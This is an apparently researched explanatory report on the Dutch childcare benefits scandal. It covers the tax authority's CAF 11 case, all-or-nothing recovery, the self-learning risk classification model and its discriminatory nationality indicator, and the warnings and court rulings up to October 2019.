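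The tax authority also had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million a year for extra checks on benefits, including €16.5 million from the Ministry of Social Affairs' childcare budget, and the ministries wanted the money back. Gerard Blankestijn, director of the Benefits department, testified that the savings came from regular work, such as rejecting incorrect applications. The department could therefore count benefits it had refused because of mistakes toward its savings target, without having to uncover fraud.

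Checking claims also took staff away from correcting the department's own errors. In December 2018, on her second day as director, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them were checking claims to meet the savings target.

In early 2014 Asscher approved a Ministry of Social Affairs project to force poorly performing childminding agencies out of business. One method was to stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, which would cut off the agency's income. Officials knew they would find such errors, because about 80% of agencies did not even have timesheets. Asscher testified that he had not realised he was approving this method. Marcelis Boereboom, a senior official at the ministry, defended it on the ground that the law made parents responsible for their paperwork, but this did not oblige the ministry to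 use parents' benefits to put pressure on agencies.

### CAF and the assumption that most parents were guilty

In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF, short for *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*, to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud or made it possible. CAF could investigate an agency but could not stop anyone's benefit. It passed its findings to the Benefits department, which could then investigate all of the agency's clients. CAF's childcare investigations rarely led to prosecutions, but the department often stopped parents' benefits as a result of them.

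At an evaluation in February 2014, Hans Blokpoel, one of the tax authority's top managers, described a suspect agency's clients as 80% bad and 20% good. He later testified that he had no particular evidence for these figures and had meant to warn that innocent people would suffer. The management team nevertheless accepted the approach. That month it also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

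The managers agreed that politicians should know about the 80/20 assumption. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of what happened to it. Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers in February 2014, could not remember whether anyone had told him about the assumption.

Even if the assumption had been correct, the method would have harmed about 1,800 honest people, a fifth of the benefit recipients involved. The government later counted about 9,000 recipients in 170 CAF cases, according to the record of a debate in the Dutch House of Representatives.

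### CAF 11: benefits stopped first, evidence requested later

CAF 11 began with reports from municipal health services about a childminding agency called Dadim. In late 2013 inspectors visited its childminders and found missing or doubtful timesheets, including some that recorded care on 29 February in a non-leap year. They advised the Benefits department to invite each parent to bring in evidence.

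On 10 April 2014 the department's enforcement managers decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. Inspectors did not examine the agency's own records until 21 May. The tax authority then consulted fraud investigators and prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim, but it still stopped the benefits.

The law set out four steps for dealing with a doubtful claim. Van den Berg and colleagues compared them with what the tax authority had done.

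| What the law required | What the tax authority did |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the parent for evidence | Asked in July 2014, after it had already entered the end of the benefit in its system |
| 2. Send a reminder if evidence is missing | Skipped this step |
| 3. Suspend payment if there is a concrete reason for suspicion | Skipped this step |
| 4. End the benefit if the parent proves not to be entitled to it | Did this first, on 9 July 2014, with effect from 1 September |

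The tax authority said that parents might have fabricated evidence if it had asked for it before stopping their payments. The Ombudsman rejected this because parents could forge documents at any stage. The authority also argued that about €2.4 million a year was at stake, and that stopping payments early would keep any later debt from growing. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen heard a technical explanation, that the computer system could end a benefit but not suspend one. Some people inside the tax authority doubted at the time whether the procedure was correct, but nobody acted on their concerns.

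In mid-July, when many parents were on holiday, the department wrote to them that it would pay no more benefit for 2014 until it had reviewed their claim. In a second letter, it asked them to come in with evidence. In August the tax authority formally ended the benefit from September, and in October it wrote that parents had not proved payment for all the hours they had claimed. In November it set the benefit for the whole of 2014 at zero. In many cases it also demanded back the benefits for 2012, 2013 or both.

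All-or-nothing recovery made stopping the payments far more damaging. Without the benefit, many parents could not afford childcare from September onwards. The tax authority then said they had not paid the full year's costs, and on that basis reclaimed the benefit for January to August as well. One mother had to repay €7,111 for those eight months, until the Council of State ruled in March 2017 that she had been entitled to the money.

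Parents could have protected their benefit for the rest of the year by applying again, but the computer system rejected new applications with a starting date of 1 September. According to the tax authority, the system would have accepted 2 September. The authority chose not to tell parents this because it doubted their existing claims, and it told staff not to promise them anything.

Officials then searched the parents' documents for mistakes. If the first official found nothing wrong, a senior colleague rechecked the file, but rejections did not get the same scrutiny. Some files lacked documents because staff had made scanning errors. A counter clerk noted that one couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing. Van den Berg and colleagues found that the department had not given any parent a second chance to supply documents. An internal review in early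 2016 acknowledged that staff had mainly looked for grounds to reject each claim.

The checks found that some parents had not paid their bills and that some childminders had returned parents' payments. But very many of the faults were missing signatures, missing proof of payment or amounts that did not quite match. By 24 December 2019 the government had compensated 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents under a scheme intended to exclude cases with serious irregularities. The scheme compensated parents for biased treatment, so the payments do not prove that all 280 had been entitled to their full benefit, but they make it hard to believe that 80% of the parents had committed fraud.

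Parents filed 390 objections. They struggled to argue their case because the decisions did not specify which documents were missing or wrong. The tax authority missed the legal deadline for answering in 41% of cases, by an average of 18 months, and did not tell parents about the delay. Managers recognised the backlog in mid-2016 and took another year to clear it. Some parents kept their children in childcare while they waited, hoping to win, and their debts to the tax authority grew.

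In its final report, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, the Donner committee (Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen) repeated its interim conclusion that the biased checks had harmed parents more than the sudden stop in benefits. In a written answer in September 2017, the government had defended the approach as fitting the political and social context of 2013 and 2014 (Tweede Kamer, 2017). The political climate helps explain why officials were so quick to suspect parents, but it did not force them to break the rules on stopping benefits. The law already allowed them to suspend payments while they investigated a well-founded suspicion of fraud.

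## The Dutch risk classification model

Fraud teams such as CAF reached parents through their childcare agencies. The tax authority also used a self-learning risk classification model to select individual applications for checks. Each month the model ranked new applications and changes to existing ones by their risk of containing an error, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model did not determine who was entitled to benefit or calculate any debt.

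### How the model learned and scored applications

The fullest account of the model is in the state secretary for Finance's letters to parliament, sent after the model had gone out of use. Staff of the Benefits department built it in 2013 for childcare benefit and rent benefit, and used it from April 2013 to November 2019, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 26 November. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed by the Tweede Kamer, a Deloitte analytics manager was questioned about his work developing the model further between June 2013 and June 2016.

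Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that colleagues had reviewed by hand and judged correct or incorrect. They also supplied indicators, such as income, existing benefit debts, the type of childcare and its distance from the home. The model identified values that occurred more often among the incorrect applications. For example, if errors were more common when the childcare was far away, it might set a threshold at 10 kilometres and raise the score of applications beyond it. A small parental contribution often raised the score, because reviewers had found more errors among parents who paid little of the cost themselves. Since the subsidy covers most of the cost for the poorest parents, a small contribution was also a sign of a low income.

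The model weighed the indicators in combination. The Ministerie van Financiën's second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, gives the example of two people registered at one address. They could be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children, which would be unusual for a childcare claim. The model therefore linked the number of people at the address to the number of children there. Staff regularly added new examples, and the weights and thresholds changed with them, so the ministry could not calculate how much any one indicator had added to a score.

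Scores ran from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. No score automatically led to a check, because the number of checks depended on how many staff were available. The department also left out applications in which nothing had changed, those with a pending objection and those it had recently checked. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, January 2024) counted 26,054 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or about 370 a month, and 66,828 rent reviews over the same period.

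Reviewers received only the applicant's citizen service number, a personal number used by Dutch government bodies, and did not know the score or the reason for selection. In an answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the government said reviewers could not distinguish between people by this number alone. But reviewers also did not know what error to look for, so they checked the application against the legal conditions in general. They might request a few documents or complete proof for a longer period. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while existing recipients kept receiving their old amount without the increase they had requested.

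### Which parents the model selected

In November 2019, at the request of the Donner committee, the tax authority analysed the 1,000 childcare benefit applications with the highest risk scores from one month of that year. Single parents made up 86.9% of this group, compared with 14.0% of other recipients. This was a one-off sample, and staff may not have reviewed all 1,000 applications.

The Dutch Finance Ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in April 2022, compared the people staff had reviewed with all recipients. The table gives its childcare figures for 2015 to 2019.

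| | Reviewed after selection | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Average distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Median time since activation of the citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

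The ministry attributed this pattern partly to the benefit itself, because people with low incomes receive the largest amounts and can face the largest repayments. But the model estimated how likely an error was, so the size of the benefit alone does not explain the higher scores.

Some indicators concerned how people filled in the form. One indicator for rent benefit was whether the stated rent was divisible by 10, probably because a round number might be a guess instead of the figure in the contract. The stated rent was divisible by 10 in 42% of the selected applications and 6% of all applications.

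### How earlier corrections can steer later checks

A model trained on earlier corrections can send staff back to the people they already suspected. Suppose two groups of parents each submit 1,000 applications, 100 of which contain an error. Fraud staff have always been more suspicious of group A, so they have checked 200 of its applications and only 50 from group B.

An analyst then trains a model, using the known errors as examples of incorrect applications and a random sample of accepted applications as examples of correct ones. Applications from group A make up 80% of the incorrect examples but only half of the correct ones, so the model gives group A members higher scores. Staff have time for 100 more checks and do them all on group A.

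| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications containing an error | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Earlier checks | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found in earlier checks | 20 | 5 |
| Share of known errors | 80% | 20% |
| New checks | 100 | 0 |
| Errors found in new checks | 10 | 0 |
| Share of known errors after new checks | 86% | 14% |

A hundred checks in group B would also have found ten errors. But the ten new errors seem to confirm that the model was right about group A, and the analyst adds them to the training examples.

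The analyst could have avoided this by taking the correct examples from the earlier checks as well, since the training data would then have had the same 10% error rate in both groups. Random checks would also have exposed the mistake.

The Dutch tax authority took both precautions to some extent. It trained the model on reviewed applications, both correct and incorrect, and over the years added some that staff had selected at random. But in 2013 it also took examples of risky applications from the predecessor of its fraud register, which is closer to what the analyst did. It later added the results of the model's own selections, along with reviews of people on a watchlist, whose applications staff checked every time something changed.

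The documents therefore show that the results of selective checks went back into the training data, but not that this made the model more biased over time. According to the ministry, the nationality indicator lost influence as the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, which is the opposite of what happens to group A in the example. Still, the ministry wrote in November 2021 that it could not rule out bias. It may be too late to find out, because the weights kept changing and the department can no longer retrieve the indicator scores for 2014.

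The results of the checks could easily look like evidence that the model worked. Reviewers stopped the benefit in 39% of childcare cases, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the Benefits department commissioned, interpreted the reductions across both benefits as having spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment.

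However, a reduction was weak evidence that the original claim had been wrong. The ministry acknowledged that the department had wrongly corrected benefits when people did not send documents or when staff failed to record them properly. Staff requested documents in 18,306 childcare cases and received none in 7,946. In 6,699 cases, they requested documents and then stopped the benefit without sending a reminder. If these cases were fed back into the training data as incorrect applications, the model was partly being trained to recognise people who did not answer letters.

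### Nationality and the age of the citizen service number

One indicator recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score but could not lead to selection by itself. Staff included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud case and because, in their experience, people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications.

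The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the department's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could have discriminatory effects. The department kept the indicator in the childcare model until October 2018 and in the rent model until April 2019. It removed the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors.

In April 2017 the Dutch data protection regulator received a tip that the tax authority was recording parents' dual nationality and perhaps using nationality to select people for checks. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on Dutch applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the Benefits department admitted that this reply had been partly incorrect and incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said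 the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

The regulator published its findings in July 2020 in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found that the tax authority had broken the law in three ways:

- It had kept data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants, which it did not need.
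- It had used nationality in the risk classification model, although a less intrusive method was available.
- It had used nationality to look for organised fraud.

The regulator considered it discriminatory to use nationality in the model and in fraud investigations, because neither use had an objective justification. In December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million, Nextens reported.

The ministry's April 2022 analysis highlighted another indicator, the "age" of the citizen service number, meaning the time since the number was activated. According to the department's data protection assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Removing the nationality question therefore left some information about foreign origin in the model. Removing an indicator could also increase the influence of others.

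*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the Benefits department under its new name, Dienst Toeslagen, said this indicator had a discriminatory effect and linked that effect to the large number of single, low-income and non-Dutch applicants among those selected. The connection with nationality is clear, but the evidence that this indicator also accounts for the single and low-income applicants is weaker, because the 2022 analysis on which the study relied had concluded that nobody could isolate the effect of a single indicator.

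### Amnesty International's criticism

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argued that the model amounted to racial profiling. The government had objected that checking for Dutch citizenship was different from using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people partly on whether they are Dutch still uses nationality, even if the model treats all foreign nationalities alike. The regulator had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier.

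Amnesty also called the model a "black box", because staff could not see why it had given an application a high score, and parents could not defend themselves against a suspicion that nobody explained to them. Amnesty wanted the government to ban self-learning algorithms in public-sector decisions that affect people's rights, and to compensate parents whom the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch.

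In some of Amnesty's examples, officials discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

Amnesty said that people's benefits were suspended as soon as the model selected them. The ministry later specified in letters that the department held back the first payment for new applicants, but only the requested increase for people already receiving benefit. Existing recipients could still lose their benefit if the reviewer then found a fault.

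### FSV and the watchlist

FSV, short for *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, was the tax authority's register of possible fraud. An employee at the Benefits department's fraud desk chose which reports of suspected benefit fraud to enter, and an entry was often the start of an investigation. The register had no automatic connection to the model, except that its predecessor supplied training examples in 2013.

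About half of the people in FSV also ended up on the department's watchlist. Fraud staff added them by hand, and the Ministerie van Financiën could not explain why staff had added some people and not others. For a long time afterwards, staff checked every application or change that people on the watchlist submitted, and each check exposed those people to the strict rules again.

The tax authority switched FSV off on 27 February 2020 because it breached privacy law in several ways. Selection by the model did not normally lead to an entry in FSV. PwC found that about 2% of the reviewed applications were followed by an entry, but could not tell whether the review had caused it.

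### How much harm the model caused

The model increased some parents' chances of a check, and the strict rules made any check financially risky. Childcare applicants selected by the model had an average annual benefit of €9,971 before the review, and the review reduced it by an average of €4,488. In 4,742 cases the reduction was more than €10,000. Some reviewers probably cut too much, because the final award for the year averaged €1,021 more than the amount left after the review. Changes in parents' circumstances may also have contributed to the difference.

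A comparison with rent benefit helps separate the model's effects from those of the rules. The department used the same kind of model for both benefits, and reviewers reduced them by similar proportions, 42.5% for rent and 45% for childcare. But the average reduction in rent benefit was only €896. The tax authority labelled the person as having acted with intent or gross negligence after about 12% of the childcare reviews, compared with about 1% of the rent reviews. The Dienst Toeslagen study suggested that this difference might exist because the tax authority applied the label to debts above a certain amount. Being selected by the model therefore did far more harm when the benefit was large and the penalties depended on the size of the debt.

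The study also compared how reviewers treated people selected by the model and people selected in other ways. Staff examined 1,200 files from each group, half of them childcare cases. In the childcare comparison group, the department had checked people because their benefit was high. Reviewers treated the two childcare groups much alike, but among people who had not fully answered a request for documents, those selected by the model were more likely to get a reminder (71 of 221, compared with 14 of 197). Across the full childcare groups, people selected by the model were also more likely to end up with a flag that sent all their later changes to a reviewer (233 of 600, compared with 186 of 600).

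The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether the model's selections were justified. Its results still suggest that reviewers were about equally strict regardless of how a childcare case had reached them. With another selection method but the same rules, the department would probably have harmed a similar number of parents, but fewer of them might have been single, poor or foreign.

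Most of the scandal's victims seem to have got into trouble without the model. It selected 20,022 childcare applicants between 2014 and 2019, and by January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims. That is less than a quarter of the 19,000 parents who, according to Amnesty, had already received at least €30,000 in compensation by June 2021. The count of 4,451 leaves out selections made in 2013, for which records are incomplete, and some of the parents it includes may have got into trouble through another check.

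The model also had some influence on the fraud teams. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations had not used it. Journalists' questions led to another search, and the state secretary corrected that statement in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The department had added risk scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped decide whether CAF should investigate.

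PwC examined 79 of these assessments from 2016 to 2019. The screening team had used scores in 41 of them, covering more than 9,000 people, but the scores had contributed to a CAF investigation in only three, involving 139 people. The department also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other government bodies. It chose 56 of them solely because of a high score.

PwC concluded that the scores had not directly led to corrections or stopped benefits, but had helped the department decide which cases to select and prioritize. The finding is narrow because a person the model selected could still lose benefits when a reviewer examined the case. PwC also could not establish how widely staff had shared the scores, because the department had kept no record of informal requests and the investigation did not cover individual employees' mailboxes.

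Amnesty's position is partly consistent with these findings. It saw algorithmic selection as central to the discrimination, but called the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. CAF 11 began with reports about a childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing recovery rules were older than the model. But the model had a large effect on who faced those rules, and treating people as more suspect because they were foreign was wrong even when the reviewer left their benefit unchanged.

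### How the model was switched off and made public

The department stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It kept using the scores from the last run to select addresses for inspections until mid-July 2020. That month its managers abandoned the model permanently because it did not comply with European privacy law. They had not properly described its privacy risks or the measures against them, and did not approve the required assessment until March 2021.

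Parliament received a technical briefing on risk models in July 2020, and some documents came out through freedom of information requests over the following months. The day after Amnesty published its report in October 2021, Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, asked the government to release the model. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen replied that she could not hand over the software in readable form. On 26 November she sent parliament an explanation and more than 70 documents. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists them, including a 75-page data protection assessment and a description of the selection process from March 2014.

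Secrecy probably delayed action on the nationality indicator. If the tax authority had answered the regulator truthfully in July 2017, the regulator could have challenged the indicator more than a year before the department removed it from the childcare model. But the department had known since 2013 that the indicator might have discriminatory effects.

Despite the model's complexity, the tax authority could have checked whom it selected by comparing the people with the highest scores to everyone else, which did not require understanding the weights. It later did this for the Donner committee using a single month's scores. Its earlier evaluations had covered the model's technical performance and financial results, but paid too little attention to its purpose and overall results. The reviewers were poorly placed to notice the pattern because they saw one case at a time and did not know why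 the model had selected it.

There is little evidence that secrecy about the model prolonged all-or-nothing recovery. Officials could see what that practice did to parents without knowing how the department selected them, and had described the consequences to ministers by 2014. The practice had ended two years before the main documents about the model came out in November 2021.

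## Warnings, court rulings and the end of the Dutch practice

By late 2012, officials were warning ministers about all-or-nothing recovery, which continued for another seven years. The warnings had little effect, partly because two ministries shared responsibility for childcare benefit and partly because the Council of State kept ruling that the practice was lawful.

### Early warnings, 2012 to 2016

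In late 2012 officials advised Frans Weekers, the state secretary for Finance, not to reclaim every year's benefit from clients of De Appelbloesem, the bankrupt childminding agency, because they worried about the effect on parents and about bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be milder still and ask parents only for the contribution they had not paid. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery again. According to the 2020 committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, his officials then told him he had no other legal option, and he gave way.

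In August 2013, officials told Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare, that reclaiming the full benefit was a very harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. He told them to make sure parents and providers got good information, but did not address the penalty. Over the following year he received letters from or on behalf of De Appelbloesem parents, who had to repay between about €8,000 and more than €30,000. He answered that he could not intervene in individual cases. He later testified that he was ashamed of having left it at that and that he should have asked whether the parents were right.

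The best early chance came at the end of 2014, because of a case involving another childcare provider, De Parel. Managers at the Benefits department had decided in September that they could award proportionate benefits in such cases. In November, when officials told Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, what full recovery could do to parents, he asked in the margin why they had to repay the whole amount. The tax authority then proposed a change in the law to the Ministry of Social Affairs. Except in cases of fraud, the benefit would depend on the costs a parent had actually paid. Wiebes agreed to phone Asscher if the ministry refused.

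Social Affairs officials refused the proposal on 30 January 2015. The head of the tax authority knew within days, but nobody told Wiebes, so he did not phone. Asscher knew that the tax authority had concerns, but testified that his officials never showed him the proposal. In July they told him that limiting the recoveries was no longer a priority for Wiebes, and the committee could not find out where they got this idea. It also could not establish what happened to another decision by the Benefits managers, in February 2015, to keep awarding proportionate benefits even without a new law.

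Wiebes raised the question again in January 2016 and called in the officials working on De Parel. He testified that they spoke about the parents with "an appalling stream of vitriol" and that he left believing the parents were thoroughly malicious. According to a presentation that officials probably gave him, 87% of De Parel parents had no right to benefit. That figure was weak evidence of bad faith, because parents could lose that right over a small shortfall. Parliament then voted down a motion to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from De Parel's victims.

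Asscher's ministry was meanwhile working on a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which would have spared future parents large repayments. When the opposition MP Tjitske Siderius asked in September 2014 what he would do for parents already in debt, he referred her to the Ministry of Finance. Two years later, 20,000 parents had childcare benefit debts they could not pay off in the normal way. The new system would not have helped them, and Asscher's successor, Tamara van Ark, cancelled it in April 2018.

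### How the tax authority and the court confirmed each other

The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. Its separate judicial division ruled in an August 2011 rent benefit case that the law contained no provision for waiving or reducing a recovery. The judges applied the same reasoning to childcare benefit for the next eight years.

Parents tried several arguments against this. In 2013 one parent argued that repayment would cause her serious financial hardship, and the court answered that the tax authority had no power to take this into account. In 2014 another relied on the European right to property, but the court held that an advance payment was not the parent's property. As late as 2018, the court ruled that a parent had no right to any benefit because €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill, about 1.1%, was unpaid.

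The parents' most promising argument was the principle of proportionality in the General Administrative Law Act, under which a decision must not harm someone out of proportion to its purpose. In June 2016 the court explained in detail that the principle did not help them, because an authority weighs people's interests only where the law leaves it a choice, and in the court's view the childcare benefit rules left none. The law professor Sjoerd Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the 2020 committee, pointed out that the court was therefore applying no proportionality test at all, not even a lenient one.

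The tax authority itself chose the strict reading in 2009 and then asked the courts to confirm it. In the 2016 case it told the judges that the law did not allow it to count the costs a parent had paid, and the judges agreed. Officials could then cite the court as the reason only parliament could help, as they had done with Weekers in 2012. Asscher gave MPs the same explanation. Bouwmeester, who studied how parliament and the courts supervised the tax authority, concluded that the rulings reinforced the practice and gave the authority no incentive to reconsider it.

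Experts disagree about whether the tax authority could have escaped this circle by itself. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, testified that the courts would have accepted a milder approach, even after the first rulings. Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the authority should have reconsidered before the court did, because it was better placed to judge warnings from bodies such as the Ombudsman. The tax authority never put a general policy of proportionate benefits before the judges, so nobody can be sure how they would have responded.

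Some lower courts interpreted the law less strictly, but Bouwmeester found that the Council of State consistently overruled them. District judges who ruled for a parent could therefore expect to be overturned on appeal, which gave them little reason to resist the strict interpretation. The president of the highest court later said that the lower courts had offered little opposition, but he conceded that his court should have done more with attempts at a proportionate approach, such as one by the Rotterdam court in 2013.

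Unlike most of the Australian tribunal rulings against Robodebt, the Council of State's decisions were public, but legal scholars paid them little attention. Zijlstra found only two authors who had criticised the all-or-nothing rulings before October 2019. The tax adviser H.A. Elbert did so in 2018, and Scheltema did so in a lecture on 5 April 2019 to an audience that included judges of the division.

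### The Palmen memo

In March 2016 Eva González Pérez, the lawyer for many of the CAF 11 parents, asked the National Ombudsman to investigate. He sent her back to the tax authority's complaints department, as he had before, and did not open an investigation until November. The managers of the Benefits department then asked Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who had just become its technical coordinator, to examine the case.

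Palmen worked on it for four months. On 8 March 2017, shortly before she finished, the Council of State ruled in favour of a CAF 11 mother because the tax authority had broken the rules on suspending payments. Palmen sent her memo to a member of the management team on 13 March. She wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly by stopping the benefits of 300 people for an invalid reason and ignoring objections for two years. She had also found no evidence of work instructions for such cases. She advised the managers to uphold González Pérez's complaint, offer the parents some form of compensation and review the department's procedures.

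The managers discussed the memo the next day, but only how to proceed, and they decided to keep examining parents one by one. When González Pérez met officials that spring, they asked her for more documents instead of talking about the stopped payments. She broke off the talks and approached Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP.

The table, based on the committee's reconstruction, shows who received the memo or should have heard of it.

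| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Benefits management team | Did not follow the advice on compensation or file the memo with its minutes |
| August to October 2017 | Two successive state secretaries, Wiebes and Menno Snel | Officials briefed them on the Ombudsman's report without mentioning the memo |
| June 2019 | Snel | Officials referred to the memo in a factsheet for him but left it out of the next version |
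| 2019 | Donner committee | Officials did not share the memo with it |
| March 2020 | Central Government Audit Service, the government's internal auditor | Received the memo three days before publishing its own report, which did not mention it |
| 20 October 2020 | House of Representatives | Received a copy without the most important passages, after Omtzigt had asked for it |
| 4 December 2020 | House of Representatives | Received the full memo, after the missing legal advice had come out at a public hearing |

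Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the Benefits department, testified that he had seen no need to mention the memo to the state secretaries. In his view, the department was following the Ombudsman's recommendations, and this covered all of Palmen's points. But the department did not offer compensation, which both Palmen and the Ombudsman had recommended.

The committee could not establish who had removed the reference in June 2019, so there is no proof that someone wanted to hide the memo from Snel. Agaath Cleyndert, who had succeeded Blankestijn, thought it unnecessary to send it to him because the court's ruling and the Ombudsman's report were already public. But neither document showed that the department's own lawyer had reached the same conclusion two years earlier and that its managers knew.

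### The Ombudsman's report of August 2017

The Ombudsman published his report on CAF 11 on 9 August 2017. He recommended that the tax authority follow the legal steps for stopping a benefit, tell parents exactly which documents were missing, reassess the rejected objections within three months, and apologise to the parents and compensate them.

Wiebes testified that he had not heard of the investigation until that day. His officials proposed accepting the conclusions and expressing regret. Wiebes thought this was too one-sided and wanted to explain why the tax authority had taken such a hard line, and in September he wrote that "we should not be too humble". That month Omtzigt asked him whether stopping and reclaiming the benefits had caused any parents significant and unnecessary harm. Wiebes answered that there was no evidence of such harm, although the Ombudsman had described the parents'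 financial difficulties five weeks earlier. He later called his answer "idiotic".

Snel succeeded him in October and accepted his officials' advice to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit. Parents who wanted compensation would have to apply for it themselves. Blankestijn testified that the department had looked for a way to pay more but found no legal basis. However, Palmen had raised the possibility of a settlement, and ministry officials recommended one in June 2019.

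Both state secretaries believed that CAF 11 was an isolated case and that the tax authority had stopped treating parents as a group in 2016. Neither asked whether it had treated other groups the same way before then. The report focused on how the department stopped benefits and handled objections in this one case. Even if Snel had followed every recommendation, parents elsewhere could still have lost a year's benefit over a small unpaid amount.

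At the Ministry of Social Affairs, childcare director Maaike van Tuyll read the report and was shocked. She contacted the Ministry of Finance, and in 2018 the tax authority assured her that it could not happen again. She did not tell Van Ark, who had taken over childcare policy in October 2017 without knowing what the report contained. Van Tuyll had been in her job for two years before she first spoke to the director of the department that paid the benefit.

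### Questions from MPs and journalists

Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, kept asking about the affair, and Snel's early concessions were small. In October 2018 he apologised to the CAF 11 parents and offered those who had waited more than two years for an answer to their objection €500 for each further half-year. Jaap Uijlenbroek, the head of the tax authority, later called this "a drop in the ocean". Van Ark had promised in July 2018 to look into proportionate benefits, but officials had not started by December. In a debate in March 2019 Snel promised that auditors would examine other CAF cases, and they began in September.

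The government's view of CAF 11 changed within a week. On 28 May 2019 journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws sent the Ministry of Finance questions about the evidence against the childminding agency. Officials reconstructed what had happened in order to answer them, and found that the tax authority had given parliament wrong information about when it received reports about the agency, and had stopped the parents' benefits carelessly. On 4 June Uijlenbroek concluded that the parents had been right, and told Snel. A factsheet from the next day recorded that staff had received orders to check parents' papers very critically because "We had to find something". The next version of the factsheet omitted this statement and the reference to Palmen's memo.

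Snel now wanted to compensate the parents. On 6 June officials recommended settling with each of them by returning the reclaimed benefit with interest, legal costs and €5,000 in damages. The State Advocate advised him to wait for the Donner committee, because it would be hard to justify refusing the same terms to parents with similar experiences in other cases. Officials at Social Affairs also warned about setting a precedent, and complained that Finance was too ready to take the blame. Snel waited, and the first compensation came after the committee reported in November.

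Snel also let the tax authority keep collecting from other parents. In August he learned that 8,405 parents were involved in other CAF cases and that 4,527 of them had tax or benefit debts. His officials advised against suspending collection for all of them, partly because people might take it as an admission that things had gone wrong in those cases too. He followed this advice until 4 November, when Omtzigt, Leijten and a third MP, Helma Lodders, tabled a motion to stop the collection. He then suspended it for all benefit debts, and testified that he had needed the pressure from parliament.

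Snel learned about the tax authority's use of the "intent or gross negligence" label in much the same way. When the Ombudsman wrote to him about debt recovery in February 2018, officials told him that the label could leave families on a minimum income for years. The department began telling parents how to protect their current benefit from deductions, but nobody proposed anything further. Snel got a fuller account in late 2019, after Leijten's party published a collection of parents' cases and MPs formally asked for information.

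The government made MPs' work harder by withholding documents. When MPs asked for internal papers on CAF 11 in the summer of 2019, Snel replied that documents for internal consultation should not become a subject of political debate. Prime Minister Mark Rutte defended this policy to the committee, arguing that officials and ministers must be able to exchange ideas freely before making decisions. But for years most MPs had not been looking for problems. Bouwmeester notes that both chambers had unanimously passed a tougher law on benefit fraud within six months of the debate on the Bulgarian gang, although the Council of State had warned them about the haste. Only a few MPs acted on the signs of trouble that followed.

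### What the court changed in October 2019

On 3 May 2019, Snel read a memo about the court's April ruling on a shortfall of about 1% and first learned that the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit over a small unpaid amount. He asked for a more flexible approach and set up the Donner committee. On 9 October he and Van Ark decided to prepare a system of proportionate benefits.

The court abandoned its old position two weeks later, on 23 October. It had asked the tax authority why an incomplete payment should have such severe consequences. The authority answered mainly that parents who risked losing only part of the benefit might overstate their costs and gamble that nobody would check. The judges accepted that deterrence mattered, but not that it justified taking the whole benefit from someone who had paid part of the costs.

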